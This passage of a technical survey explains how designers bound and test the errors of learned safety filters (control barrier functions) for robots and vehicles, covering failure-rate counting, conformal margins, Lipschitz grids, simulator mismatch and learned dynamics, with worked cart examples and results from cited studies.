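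The theorem excludes the version learned through reinforcement learning for two reasons. First, in that version's Bellman equation, the best action's score equals the state's own value, so β is 1. The equation for the margin then becomes m = m + 2ε, which has no solution unless the error ε is zero, and errors can add up from step to step with nothing to reverse them. Second, the Bellman equation has no discount to shrink errors from one update to the next, so He and colleagues can't rule out an unbounded learning error.

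The cart's rollout value has the same problem. When the score is −0.05, full braking keeps it there and no action raises it, so β is again 1. A designer therefore can't apply this margin directly to values learned from the cart's rollouts.

The experiments don't test the theorem closely. He et al. describe the simulated controller as using the original rule, Q(x, u) ≥ 0, not the relaxed one. Their comparison with the indirect filter used the reinforcement-learning version.

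### What each method needs and what it gives up

| Method | What the designer needs | Safe states most at risk of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty on overestimates | Labelled states | States that the network can't tell apart from worse ones |
| Conservative barrier function | Recordings with safe and unsafe labels, and a learned model for training and filtering | States unlike those in the recordings |
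| V-OCBF | Recordings, a safety measure, and a learned model for filtering | States where the recorded controllers rarely or never took the saving action |
| MoViL | Recordings that mark violations | States where the saving action is rare in the data |
| Margin from an error bound | An expert controller, a β well below 1, and an error bound that holds at every relevant state and action | States near the constraint, and states from which the expert fails |

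The heavier penalty is the easiest to add for a designer whose simulator can start anywhere, because it changes one line of the training loss and needs no new data. Conservative barrier functions, V-OCBF and MoViL mainly solve a problem that this designer can avoid by running more simulations where data are scarce. The calculated margin offers the strongest guarantee but needs the most knowledge. It also subtracts the same amount from the safety measure everywhere, even where the network is accurate, whereas subtracting the spread of the predictions lowers it only slightly where they agree.

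The designer has to choose the loss weights and the tightening before training. A setting that can be changed afterwards makes it easier to see how caution affects performance. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a real robot hand. A filter corrects the hand's movements to keep it from dropping an object, and one weight sets how cautious the filter is. The whole evaluation covered 4,800 target poses over 13.3 hours. When motion capture tracked the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, but the share of targets reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46.

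## How can the remaining error be measured or bounded?

A cautious barrier function can still accept false-safe states. A designer with a simulator can estimate how many by drawing new starting states that the finished function scores at zero or more, running the fallback policy from each, and counting the runs that fail.

### Counting failures in fresh runs

Suppose 300 independent runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the designer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. N runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/N at the same confidence, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

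A few failures don't ruin the test, but they make it longer. With k failures in N runs, the limit is the rate ε at which k failures or fewer would have a chance of only 5%:

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N.

| Failures | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

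The upper confidence limit on the true collision rate depends on the number of runs as well as the observed rate. In the aircraft experiment of Squires and colleagues, 0.5% of runs had a collision. The limit would be about 1% if there were 1,000 runs and just over 0.5% if there were 100,000.

Running the fallback policy from accepted states shows whether they are false-safe. To test the whole filter, the designer has to run the filtered controller instead, and the result applies only to the nominal controller used in the test. Both tests need new initial states. If the designer retrains the network because of the failures, the old initial states can no longer give an unbiased failure rate.

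*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) tested a learned safety value for three simulated cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. Of 3,684,118 runs from one learned safe set, 731 failed, so with 90% confidence at least 99.979% of that set is safe.

Lin and Bansal also compared stricter and looser thresholds for calling a state safe. Accepting only a set with no observed failures gave a failure rate below 0.001%. Allowing some failures raised this bound to 0.026% but made the certified set 45% larger. Comparing many thresholds on the same runs makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. They avoided this problem by allowing each bound only a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being wrong, so the chance of any error stays negligible even after thousands of comparisons. This requires about 12 times as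 many failure-free runs as 95% confidence does.

### Why the average error is the wrong figure

Researchers often report a network's mean squared error on validation data. For a barrier function, this figure can rank a dangerous network above a harmless one. Take the cart at v = −1, which is doomed below p = 0.55 because it travels 0.55 before it stops. With positions spread evenly from 0 to 4, compare two networks:

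| Network | Mean squared error | False-safe strip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 too low everywhere | 0.04 | None |
| Exact, except 0.1 too high from p = 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.00025 | 0.1 wide |

The second network's error is 160 times smaller, yet it accepts every starting state in the strip from which failure is unavoidable. A validity score can hide the same problem because it is also an average over sampled states.

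A more useful figure is the share of unsafe starts that the network scores as safe, or the highest score it gives to any unsafe start. Lin and Bansal retrained their networks on rollout results, weighting overestimates 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates, and kept the version from the stage of training where the highest score for any unsafe validation state was lowest. At a permitted failure rate of 0.01%, the certified set grew by 2.3% for the three cars and by 9.6% for a rocket that had to reach its landing zone. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, only the retrained network had a certifiable set.

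The tests should also concentrate on states with fitted values just above zero. In the earlier example with normal errors, only about 1% of random positions fell in the cart's false-safe strip, so 300 random starts would all miss it 5% of the time. But about one in five positions with a fitted value between 0 and 0.2 is false-safe, so 15 starts from this band would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

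The failure rate in the band is much higher than the rate over the whole safe set, so the designer should report the two separately. To calculate the overall rate, the designer multiplies the failure rates inside and outside the band by each region's share of the accepted states and adds the results. States further from the edge still need some tests, because a network can be badly wrong in unexpected places.

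### Choosing a margin from 1,000 starts

Fresh runs can also show how much to subtract from the scores. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting limits on the errors of any predictor, does this without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. For a barrier value it works as follows:

1. Draw n starting states that played no part in training.
2. Run the simulator from each start to get its rollout value h(x).
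3. Record the overestimate, max{ 0, ĥ(x) − h(x) }.
4. Sort the overestimates from smallest to largest.
5. To allow a share α of larger overestimates, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and subtract it from every future score.

Suppose the designer uses 1,000 starts and allows a 5% chance that a new start's overestimate exceeds the margin. Then (1,001)(0.95) = 950.95, which rounds up to 951, so the margin is the 951st smallest overestimate. A new start drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any place when all 1,001 are ranked by overestimate, so the probability that its overestimate is no larger than the margin is at least 951/1,001, or just over 95%.

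If the errors happen to be normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the margins are roughly these:

| Promised rate | Position in the list | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 901 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 951 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 991 | 0.23 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 99.99% | 1,001 | No finite amount |

The last row is impossible because it requires a 1,001st entry, which the list does not have. A 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999 starts. With the 95% margin, the cart's false-safe strip narrows from 0.04 to about 0.002, and the edge of the safe set moves back by 0.16.

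The 95% is an average over all sets of 1,000 starts the designer might have drawn. For a particular set, the true rate typically lies between 93.6% and 96.4%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95% should take the 962nd overestimate instead of the 951st.

The same procedure can choose k, the number of standard deviations to subtract from the mean prediction of an ensemble or of repeated dropout passes. The designer records how many standard deviations the mean prediction lies above the rollout value, instead of the plain overestimate, and uses the chosen entry in the sorted list as k. This corrects a spread that is too small, as it was in the aircraft experiment, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution.

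### A rate over starts is not a rate over states

A 95% guarantee limits the share of overestimates beyond the margin among all starts drawn in the same way. If only 4% of the starts lie near the edge of the safe set, the overestimate could exceed the margin at every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The designer can address this by calibrating on unsafe starts only. From 1,000 starts whose runs failed, the designer takes the 951st smallest fitted value and accepts only states whose fitted value is higher. On average, at most 5% of unsafe starts drawn in the same way will then pass. Drawing the unsafe starts close to the edge makes the test harder, because states deep inside the unsafe region rarely pass anyway.

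The guarantee also does not cover the states that the filter steers the machine into. Conformal prediction requires the calibration starts and the later states to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. A controller whose actions the filter keeps overriding visits states near the edge far more often than random sampling does, and the filter lets its actions through most easily where the score is too high. Even without this effect, a small error rate per state can add up to a large one over a whole run. If each state had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the margin, a run of 200 states would almost certainly contain at least one that did.

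Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, acknowledge this problem and add a second stage. After calibrating the margin, they run the complete filtered controller from new starting states and count the runs that fail at any time to bound the failure rate of whole runs. Lin and Bansal had already proved that conformal prediction and the binomial count give the same bound here.

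Tabbara and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. The system has ten state variables. They trained five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, each with its own fallback policy, and calibrated on 10,000 states, each from a separate run. The filter applied the fallback policy whenever the predicted next state's score minus the margin was zero or less. The table shows the results for α = 0.06 over 50 runs. Without a filter, 46% of runs ended in a collision or off the road.

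| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin subtracted | 1.61 | 2.37 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| Runs with a violation | 8% | 22% | 2% | 4% | 6% |

The safety measure was ten times the distance to the nearest danger, so a margin of 2.37 corresponds to a distance of about 0.24 on a road 2 units wide. The networks with larger margins had more violations, partly because a large margin indicates large errors. But Tabbara and colleagues found that increasing the margin of a given network did not steadily reduce its violations either. They suggest that a large margin activates the fallback policy far from any danger, in states where the policy had little training and may behave unpredictably. Fifty runs are too few to be sure of these results, because one violation in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%.

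Their values are also discounted, so even a correct bound on the value does not rule out failure. The second stage avoids this weakness because it counts actual failures.

Tabbara and colleagues also combined the five networks into one filter, which let the nominal controller act if at least one network still accepted the next state after subtracting its own margin. The combined filter had violations in 4% of runs, better than the single networks' average of 8% but no better than the best one. Requiring only one network to accept a state weakens the statistical guarantee, because if each margin can be too small in 6% of cases, at least one of the five can be too small in up to 30%.

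Other work applies conformal prediction directly to the conditions that define a barrier function. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *CP-NCBF*, and MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) extended it in *CPED-NCBFs* to functions learned from an expert's runs. They check on held-out states that the function is positive at safe states, is negative at unsafe states, and satisfies the barrier condition. Each condition gets a third of the permitted error rate. If a high quantile of the violations is positive, they retrain the network with that much extra margin and check again. MS and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass and a unicycle, using the equations of motion to check the barrier condition. They sample densely near the edge of the safe set, so the guaranteed error rate applies to states sampled that way, not to states spread evenly over the whole space.

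### Adjusting the margin while the machine runs

A fixed margin becomes unreliable when the machine enters conditions unlike those of the calibration runs. In April 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* introduced a filter that keeps adjusting its margin. The learned function scores the present state and action. One step later, the filter calculates what that score should have been, using the current safety measure and the learned function's score for the new state. The difference between the original score and the calculated one is the latest overestimate, which the filter adds to a list of earlier ones.

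The margin is again a high quantile of the list, but the permitted error rate αₜ now changes at every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η (α − missₜ),

where α is the long-run target, missₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the change. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to increase the margin, while every other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. After many misses, the margin becomes infinite and the filter switches to the fallback policy. After a long series without any, the margin falls to zero.

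The theorem bounds how far the share of misses over T steps can be from α. If αₜ starts at its target of 0.2, the difference is at most

(0.8 + 0.05) / (0.05 T) = 17/T.

The bound puts the share of misses between 17 and 23% after 600 steps, whatever the conditions, but only between 3 and 37% after 100 steps.

This guarantee applies to the network's scores, not to collisions. The filter only compares each score with one calculated from the network's next score, so it can miss an error that successive states share. For the network that scored the doomed cart at 0.05 all the way to the line, the filter would detect no error until the last step. The paper describes the result as a soft guarantee.

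In the first experiment, a simulated car with a limited turning rate had to reach a goal past two obstacles. The filter received only camera images. The network was trained on a car with constant speed and exact steering, but in some tests the speed or steering changed randomly at every step. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, at which the network's own score was at or below the threshold of 0.1.

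| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With the adaptive margin, the filter used the fallback policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 with the fixed threshold, and the car always reached its goal. In a harder task with movable obstacles, the average number of low-scoring steps per 1,000 fell from 287 without a filter to 140 with the fixed threshold, and to 54 (α = 0.5) or 20 (α = 0.1) with the adaptive margin. But the car also reached far fewer goals in this task, falling from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with the adaptive margin.

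These results are good evidence that an adaptive margin keeps a machine in states that its network scores higher, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, because the tables report the number of low scores rather than the number of collisions.

### From samples to every state

Any method that draws random starts leaves some states untested. To cover them, the designer needs a limit on how much a function's value can change between samples. A Lipschitz constant, L, gives this limit per unit of distance. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, use it to prove that a barrier function is negative throughout a region. If every sample there scores −0.1 or less and L = 2, every state less than 0.1/2 = 0.05 from a sample scores below zero. The sampling therefore has to be dense enough that every state in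 the region is that close to a sample.

The same argument can put a limit on overestimates. Take the cart with positions from 0 to 4 and velocities from −1 to 0. Its rollout value changes by at most 1 per unit of position and 1 per unit of velocity. If the network obeys the same limits, the overestimate changes by at most 2 per unit of either. Now divide the region into squares of side s and run the simulator from the centre of each. Every state lies within s/2 of a centre in both coordinates, so its overestimate is at most

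2 × s/2 + 2 × s/2 = 2s

higher than at the centre. With s = 0.025, this is 0.05, and the grid takes 160 × 40 = 6,400 runs. If the largest overestimate at any centre is 0.12, subtracting 0.17 removes every overestimate in the region.

Each additional state variable adds a direction to cover, and the spacing in every direction has to be finer because the possible changes add up. The table shows the number of runs needed for the same allowance of 0.05, if every variable ranges from 0 to 1 and the same limits apply.

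| State variables | Values per variable | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 80 | 41 million |
| 6 | 120 | 3 trillion |
| 16 | 320 | 10⁴⁰ |

At a million runs per second, covering six variables would take about five weeks. Covering sixteen, the number in the F-16 simulation of So and colleagues, is infeasible.

The Lipschitz constants are also hard to obtain. If one simulated step can increase the distance between neighbouring states by 10%, a hundred steps can increase it by a factor of almost 14,000. When a robot touches an object, its rollout value may jump, and then no finite constant exists. He et al. question whether a reasonably tight constant can be found for unknown dynamics. Slopes measured between samples can underestimate the constant, because the steepest part may lie where nobody sampled. The tightening theorem of He et al. avoids Lipschitz constants but needs an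 error bound that holds everywhere, which they propose to get from separate verification tools.

Lindemann and colleagues assume an approximate model of the machine with known error limits, which a black-box simulator does not provide. Their guarantee also shrinks the safe set. For example, if the function must be at least 0.1 at safe samples and at most −0.1 at unsafe ones, and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, then a buffer at least 0.2 wide must separate the two groups.

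### A guarantee from single steps

A method that looks only one step ahead avoids the growth of differences over a long run. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, published such a method in November 2025. It learns from recorded transitions and needs no equations of motion. With two state variables, the sampled states become the corners of triangles that cover the region, and the barrier function is a flat surface over each triangle. An optimiser chooses the scores at the corners. At each corner, at least one recorded action must lead to a next state x′ with

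h(x′) > a h(x) + b L c,

where a is a non-negative number that the optimiser chooses for each triangle, b limits the slope of h, L limits how much the next state can change when the present state and action change, and c is the size of the triangle.

The term bLc accounts for any difference between the corners and the inside of the triangle. If the condition holds at every corner, then every state in the safe set has an action that leads to another state in the safe set. One such action is a weighted average of the actions recorded at the corners, so the machine can stay safe without predicting the next state. Strong and colleagues call the guarantee deterministic because it has no failure rate or confidence level.

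The proof assumes that L is known, though a loose upper bound is enough. Strong and colleagues point to ways of estimating L from data, but the guarantee is lost if the estimate is too low. The extra term also rules out any safe set in which the best action from the edge only leads back to the edge. The cart's own safe set is one of these, because full braking leaves an approaching cart's score unchanged. The method could certify at most a smaller set.

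All the examples have two state variables. The largest used 10,201 transitions, from states spaced 0.02 apart, for a system with no actions to choose. Its L is 4.05 and its triangles are 0.028 across, so the next score has to exceed a h(x) by 0.11 even if the slope of h is at most 1. The only example with actions had 441 states and 21 actions for each, or 9,261 transitions, and its safe set came close to the largest possible one. Each round of the optimisation took 1 to 110 seconds, and the examples needed 23 to 10,000 rounds.

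In a test by Strong and colleagues, a version of their method that added samples where they were needed used 453 transitions, compared with 441 for a uniform grid on the same system. They argue that the method needs fewer samples than a grid because only some regions require small triangles, but this test doesn't show a saving. Standard methods for dividing a space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, also become difficult to use beyond six dimensions, although newer methods can handle up to 17.

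A designer who has the equations of motion can check a trained network without samples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes linear upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a region of states. If the bounds satisfy the barrier condition, so does every state in the region. The method can handle larger networks than tools that reason about the exact nonlinear conditions.

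### What each method needs

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Enough to have a black-box simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | Independent starts, drawn as in later use | A limit on the failure rate, with a stated confidence | Yes |
| Fixed conformal margin | Later states are exchangeable with the calibration starts | Overestimates exceed the margin at no more than a chosen rate, on average | Yes |
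| Adaptive conformal margin | The filter can observe the result of each step | A long-run limit on how often the network's next score breaks its bound | Yes |
| Grid of runs with a Lipschitz constant | A correct limit on how fast the values change | No overestimate in the region larger than the calculated limit | No, the limit must come from elsewhere |
| Single steps with triangles | A deterministic machine and a correct limit on how fast its motion changes | The machine can stay in the safe set forever | No, the limit must come from elsewhere |
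| Linear bound propagation | Equations of motion | The barrier condition holds throughout the checked region | No |

For most machines that are too complicated to model with equations, only the first three methods are realistic. A designer can combine two of them by using one batch of starting states to set the margin and a separate batch to test the finished filter in complete runs. The test should use starting states expected in use and the nominal controller that the filter will supervise. If that controller changes, the designer needs to repeat the test, because a different controller will push the machine into different parts of the safe set.

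## What if the simulator differs from the real system?

If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, even a network that fits every label perfectly scores some doomed states as safe.

Take a smoothly moving cart at v = −1. With a simulated deceleration of 1, it stops within 1²/2 = 0.5, so the learned safe set begins at p = 0.5. If the real brakes manage only 0.8, the cart needs

1² / (2 × 0.8) = 0.625.

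Every position between 0.5 and 0.625 is then false-safe. From p = 0.55, for example, the simulated cart stops at 0.05 and the real one at −0.075. The false-safe strip is v²/8 wide, so at v = −2 its width is 0.5. A fixed margin large enough to cover this would be far too strict for a slow cart.

Subtracting the spread σ of an ensemble doesn't help, because all its members learn the same wrong edge from the same simulator. New test runs in that simulator wouldn't reveal the error either, because the simulated cart does stop in time.

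Tests on real machines could expose such errors, but they are rare in this field and often reported without failure rates, as with the drone flights of So and colleagues. Completing the task on hardware is not enough evidence that a robot is safe. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot moved from simulation to hardware can keep its success rate even as its safety interventions start coming too late.

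### Varying the simulator

A common remedy in robot learning is domain randomization, which varies properties such as mass, friction and delay from one simulated run to the next. For a barrier function, the benefit depends on how the designer combines the runs. Suppose the cart's braking strength a is drawn evenly between 0.8 and 1.2. A network trained with squared error learns the average stopping distance, which at v = −1 is

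(1/0.4) ∫ 1/(2a) da, from a = 0.8 to a = 1.2, ≈ 0.507.

The edge moves by only 0.007. Keeping the lowest result of several runs from each starting point works better. With ten random strengths, the weakest is typically about 0.84, which puts the edge near 0.60, still short of 0.625.

Knoedler and colleagues also keep the worst result over randomly drawn disturbances, but they simulate while the machine is running instead of training a network in advance. At each control step, their filter simulates the fallback policy from the present state and from the state each candidate action leads to, once per disturbance. With 8 candidate actions and 20 disturbances, this takes 180 simulations per step. But if a designer discovers that the brakes are weaker than expected, they only need to correct the simulator, whereas a network trained in advance would need retraining.

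*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses randomization to include uncertainty about the simulator in the safety constraints of reinforcement learning. In the reported experiments, this kept two kinds of real robot safe without much loss of performance.

Randomization covers only the properties the designer thinks to vary, and only within the chosen ranges. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough. The researchers first had to improve their model of its actuators, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

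### Training against the worst disturbance

Random draws can miss the worst case, so another approach is to train a second network to look for it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, assume a simulator that accepts a disturbance d along with the state and action:

x′ = f(x, u, d).

The disturbance can represent an outside force or an error in the simulator. For the cart, a disturbance that changes each acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction would cover the weak brakes. The designer has to choose this limit. If it were 0.1, the robust safe set would start at 1/(2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.556, and a cart with brakes of 0.8 could still cross the line.

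For a task that consists only of avoiding failure, the scores are

For a state x, action u and disturbance d, Q(x, u, d) = min{ ρ(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }, where V(x) = max_u min_d Q(x, u, d).

The disturbance is chosen after the action, which gives it an advantage. An action passes the filter if

the lowest Q(x, u, d) over all d ≥ (1 − λ) V(x).

Searching through all disturbances for every candidate action would take too long on a complicated robot, so Oh and colleagues train three networks together: one for Q, one for the fallback policy, which is trained to raise Q, and one for the disturbance, which is trained to lower it. The disturbance network learns faster than the fallback policy, so it can adapt as the policy improves.

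At this stage, the disturbance network has mostly learned to counter the fallback policy. The filter also has to evaluate actions that this policy would never take, so the team trains a copy of the disturbance network against many different controllers. While the robot runs, this copy outputs a disturbance for each candidate action, and the filter checks the score under that disturbance.

If the network outputs anything other than the worst disturbance, the shortcut gives a score that is too high or at best correct, so the network's errors make the filter less safe.

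In an earlier test of the technique, Oh and colleagues simulated a four-legged Unitree Go2 while a disturbance network set the point, direction and force of pushes to its torso, up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 runs with the gradual filter, in 38% of runs with a filter that switched to the fallback policy at the last moment, and in 16% without a filter. Fifty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The test favoured the gradual filter because that filter predicted disturbances using the same network that pushed the robot.

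*Winning a Won Game* extends the method to tasks in which a robot must reach a target safely and then never leave it. The team first learns a score for staying, using the lower of the safety measure and a measure of how far inside the target the robot is. They then learn a score for reaching a state from which staying is possible. The filter uses the reaching score until the robot reaches such a state, then switches to the staying score.

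In the main test, a simulated Go2 had to jump a 25-centimetre gap while a disturbance network pushed it with up to 30 newtons of force. The controller under the filter could only make the robot walk. The table shows the results for each filter as percentages of 1,000 runs.

| What the filter accounts for | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
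| Avoiding failure and reaching the target | 63.4 | 87.4 | 63.3 |
| Avoiding failure, reaching the target and staying there | 86.9 | 89.7 | 86.9 |

The full method turned a walking controller into one that usually jumped and landed safely, though the robot failed in 13% of runs. The team also shows a real Go2 jumping successfully, but doesn't report how many attempts were made.

The second test used simulated races between small cars, with no disturbances and again 1,000 races per filter. The full method completed 98.0% of races without a collision and made 9.6 lasting overtakes per race. The filter that only avoided failure was just as safe but made 1.0 lasting overtakes per race. The filter that did not account for staying ahead was safe in only 56.8% of races.

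Neither test shows how much the training against disturbances helped. In the jumping test, all three filters allowed for disturbances and differed only in their goals. Trying a version trained without disturbances on a simulator with different dynamics would have been a more direct test of simulator error.

The theory guarantees safety against every disturbance within the limit, but only if the scores are exact. Oh and colleagues write that the guarantees "do not automatically extend to learned values and policies" and suggest conformal prediction as a later check.

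### Comparing predictions with observations

A machine can check its model while it runs by comparing each predicted state with the one that follows. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this comparison to adjust a filter for robots that see through cameras. The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how this list will change. The safety values come from runs predicted by the world model, so the model's errors affect the values.

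At every control step, the filter does the following:

1. Measure the distance between the z predicted for this moment and the z inferred from the new image.
2. Add this error to a list of earlier errors, and take a high quantile q of the list, using adaptive conformal inference to decide how high.
3. Predict the next state, ẑ, that the requested action would lead to.
4. Search all states within a distance q of ẑ for the lowest safety value.
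5. If this value is at or below a threshold, use the fallback policy instead of the requested action.

A cap on q keeps the search from including states that make no physical sense. The filter starts with q at the cap because it has few observations, and becomes less conservative if the predictions are accurate.

In one simulation, a car drove through a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An ensemble trained to flag unfamiliar states barely responded, because its members made similar wrong predictions. A filter that adjusts its margin by comparing the network's successive scores also failed to detect the change, because the scores were consistent with each other. The car crashed when it used either of these filters. The error between predicted and observed states rose sharply in the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

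They also tested the method on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded motions, half of which had ended with the tomato outside the bin. Across 480 runs, they compared the new filter with three others under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk of the dustpan, and with delayed camera images. All four filters prevented many failures under normal conditions. With delayed images, the best of the other three prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but this was still fast enough for the arm.

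The results were more mixed in a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the team disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images, the new filter had the highest success rate, but the ensemble-based filter had fewer failures, largely because it stalled the arm.

With the settings for the simulated arm, Cao and Bansal's theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the prediction error exceeds q in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. The bound assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it doesn't limit the number of failures. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee.

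The cart shows why a reactive method can be too late. A simulator with the wrong brakes predicts the cart's motion perfectly while it coasts, so the filter detects no error until the cart brakes. After one step of braking from v = −1, the simulator predicts a velocity of −0.9 and the real cart is at −0.92. The lowest value within 0.02 of the predicted state is only about 0.03 below the fitted value, but the fitted value is more than 0.12 too high, because the error that builds up over the whole stop is much larger than the error of a single step.

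### Learning the dynamics from the real machine

A designer can also record the real machine, fit several models of its motion to the recordings, and compute a safe set that allows for the differences between the models. For the cart, the fitted models would show that the brakes deliver about 0.8. If their estimates had a standard deviation of 0.03, subtracting three standard deviations would leave 0.71, and the safe set at v = −1 would start at 1/(2 × 0.71) ≈ 0.70. This boundary is safe but stricter than necessary.

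In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) use five networks to predict how fast the state changes. Each prediction is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the state and one that is multiplied by the action. They allow each part to be wrong by up to three standard deviations of the networks' predictions. They then compute the set of states from which the machine can stay safe even under the most harmful errors within these limits.

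The first test used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 108 degrees of upright for 0.7 seconds. With only 300 training samples, the resulting safe set lay entirely inside the true one. Using the average of the five networks and ignoring their disagreement produced a set that included unsafe states. Error limits from conformal prediction were the same for every state and had to cover the worst errors anywhere, so no state counted as safe.

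The second test used a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which carried a payload and had to stay inside a rectangle while moving at constant speed. The team recorded 120 drives with random steering, each about five seconds long, for a total of ten minutes. With the average model, the robot left the rectangle from both starting states tried. It also left when the filter used a standard hand-written model that ignored the payload. With the robust method, it stayed inside from two nearby starting states. These runs illustrate the method, but there are too few to establish a failure rate.

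The main advantage of this approach is that the designer can check the uncertainty against physical measurements. Every recorded step shows whether the next velocity fell within the predicted range. A rollout value is much harder to check on a real machine, because someone has to run the fallback policy to the end and risk a crash.

The drawback is that someone still has to compute the safe set from the models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale well to machines with many state variables; the pendulum has two and the TurtleBot has four. They also admit that the networks' disagreement may not match the real errors.

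Errors also compound when a learned model simulates many steps, because each prediction starts from the previous one. With models that predict positions and velocities, the disagreement usually grows along with the error and gives some warning. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that this warning can disappear in world models that work with compressed images. They ran such models for 50 steps in four simulated tasks. From unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The predictions seemed to shift back towards situations common in the training data. The predicted rewards were also too high. If the familiar situations are mostly safe, a barrier function trained on such runs could likewise overestimate safety.

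### Does learning the dynamics make the machine safer?

Newer methods use ensembles of dynamics models without computing a safe set on a grid. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble to predict the set of states a machine might reach. They report much safer exploration than with earlier neural-network filters, at about the same task performance.

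Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn an ensemble and a barrier function together and use both to plan 25 to 40 steps ahead. They also calculate how much slack the barrier condition needs to absorb errors in the model. If the barrier function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the predicted average next state is off by at most ε₁, and the predicted spread is too small by at most ε₂, the required slack is

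L(ε₁ + ε₂).

With L = 1, as in the experiments, errors of 0.02 and 0.01 would require a slack of 0.03. The designer must know upper limits on both errors. The resulting guarantee applies to the average next score because the machine's motion is partly random.

In tests on three simulated vehicles with two tasks each, the method violated no constraint in 1,000 runs per task after 500 training episodes. Three reinforcement-learning methods without a dynamics model trained for 5,000 episodes, and in each method's worst task, between 77 and 95% of runs were safe. A planner that used the same kind of ensemble with a simple classifier of safe and unsafe states was also safe in every run of five tasks and in 89.5% of runs of the sixth, so much of the advantage seems to come from planning with a model.

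Tayal and colleagues found the opposite using fixed recordings. Their simulated car was safer when they trained the barrier function without the learned model. The results may differ because Kaypak and colleagues kept collecting data as their controller changed, so they could correct the model in the states that the controller visited. Collecting data this way on a real machine would mean running it with a half-trained filter. Neither study compared a barrier function trained in an inaccurate simulator with one based on a model learned from the real machine.
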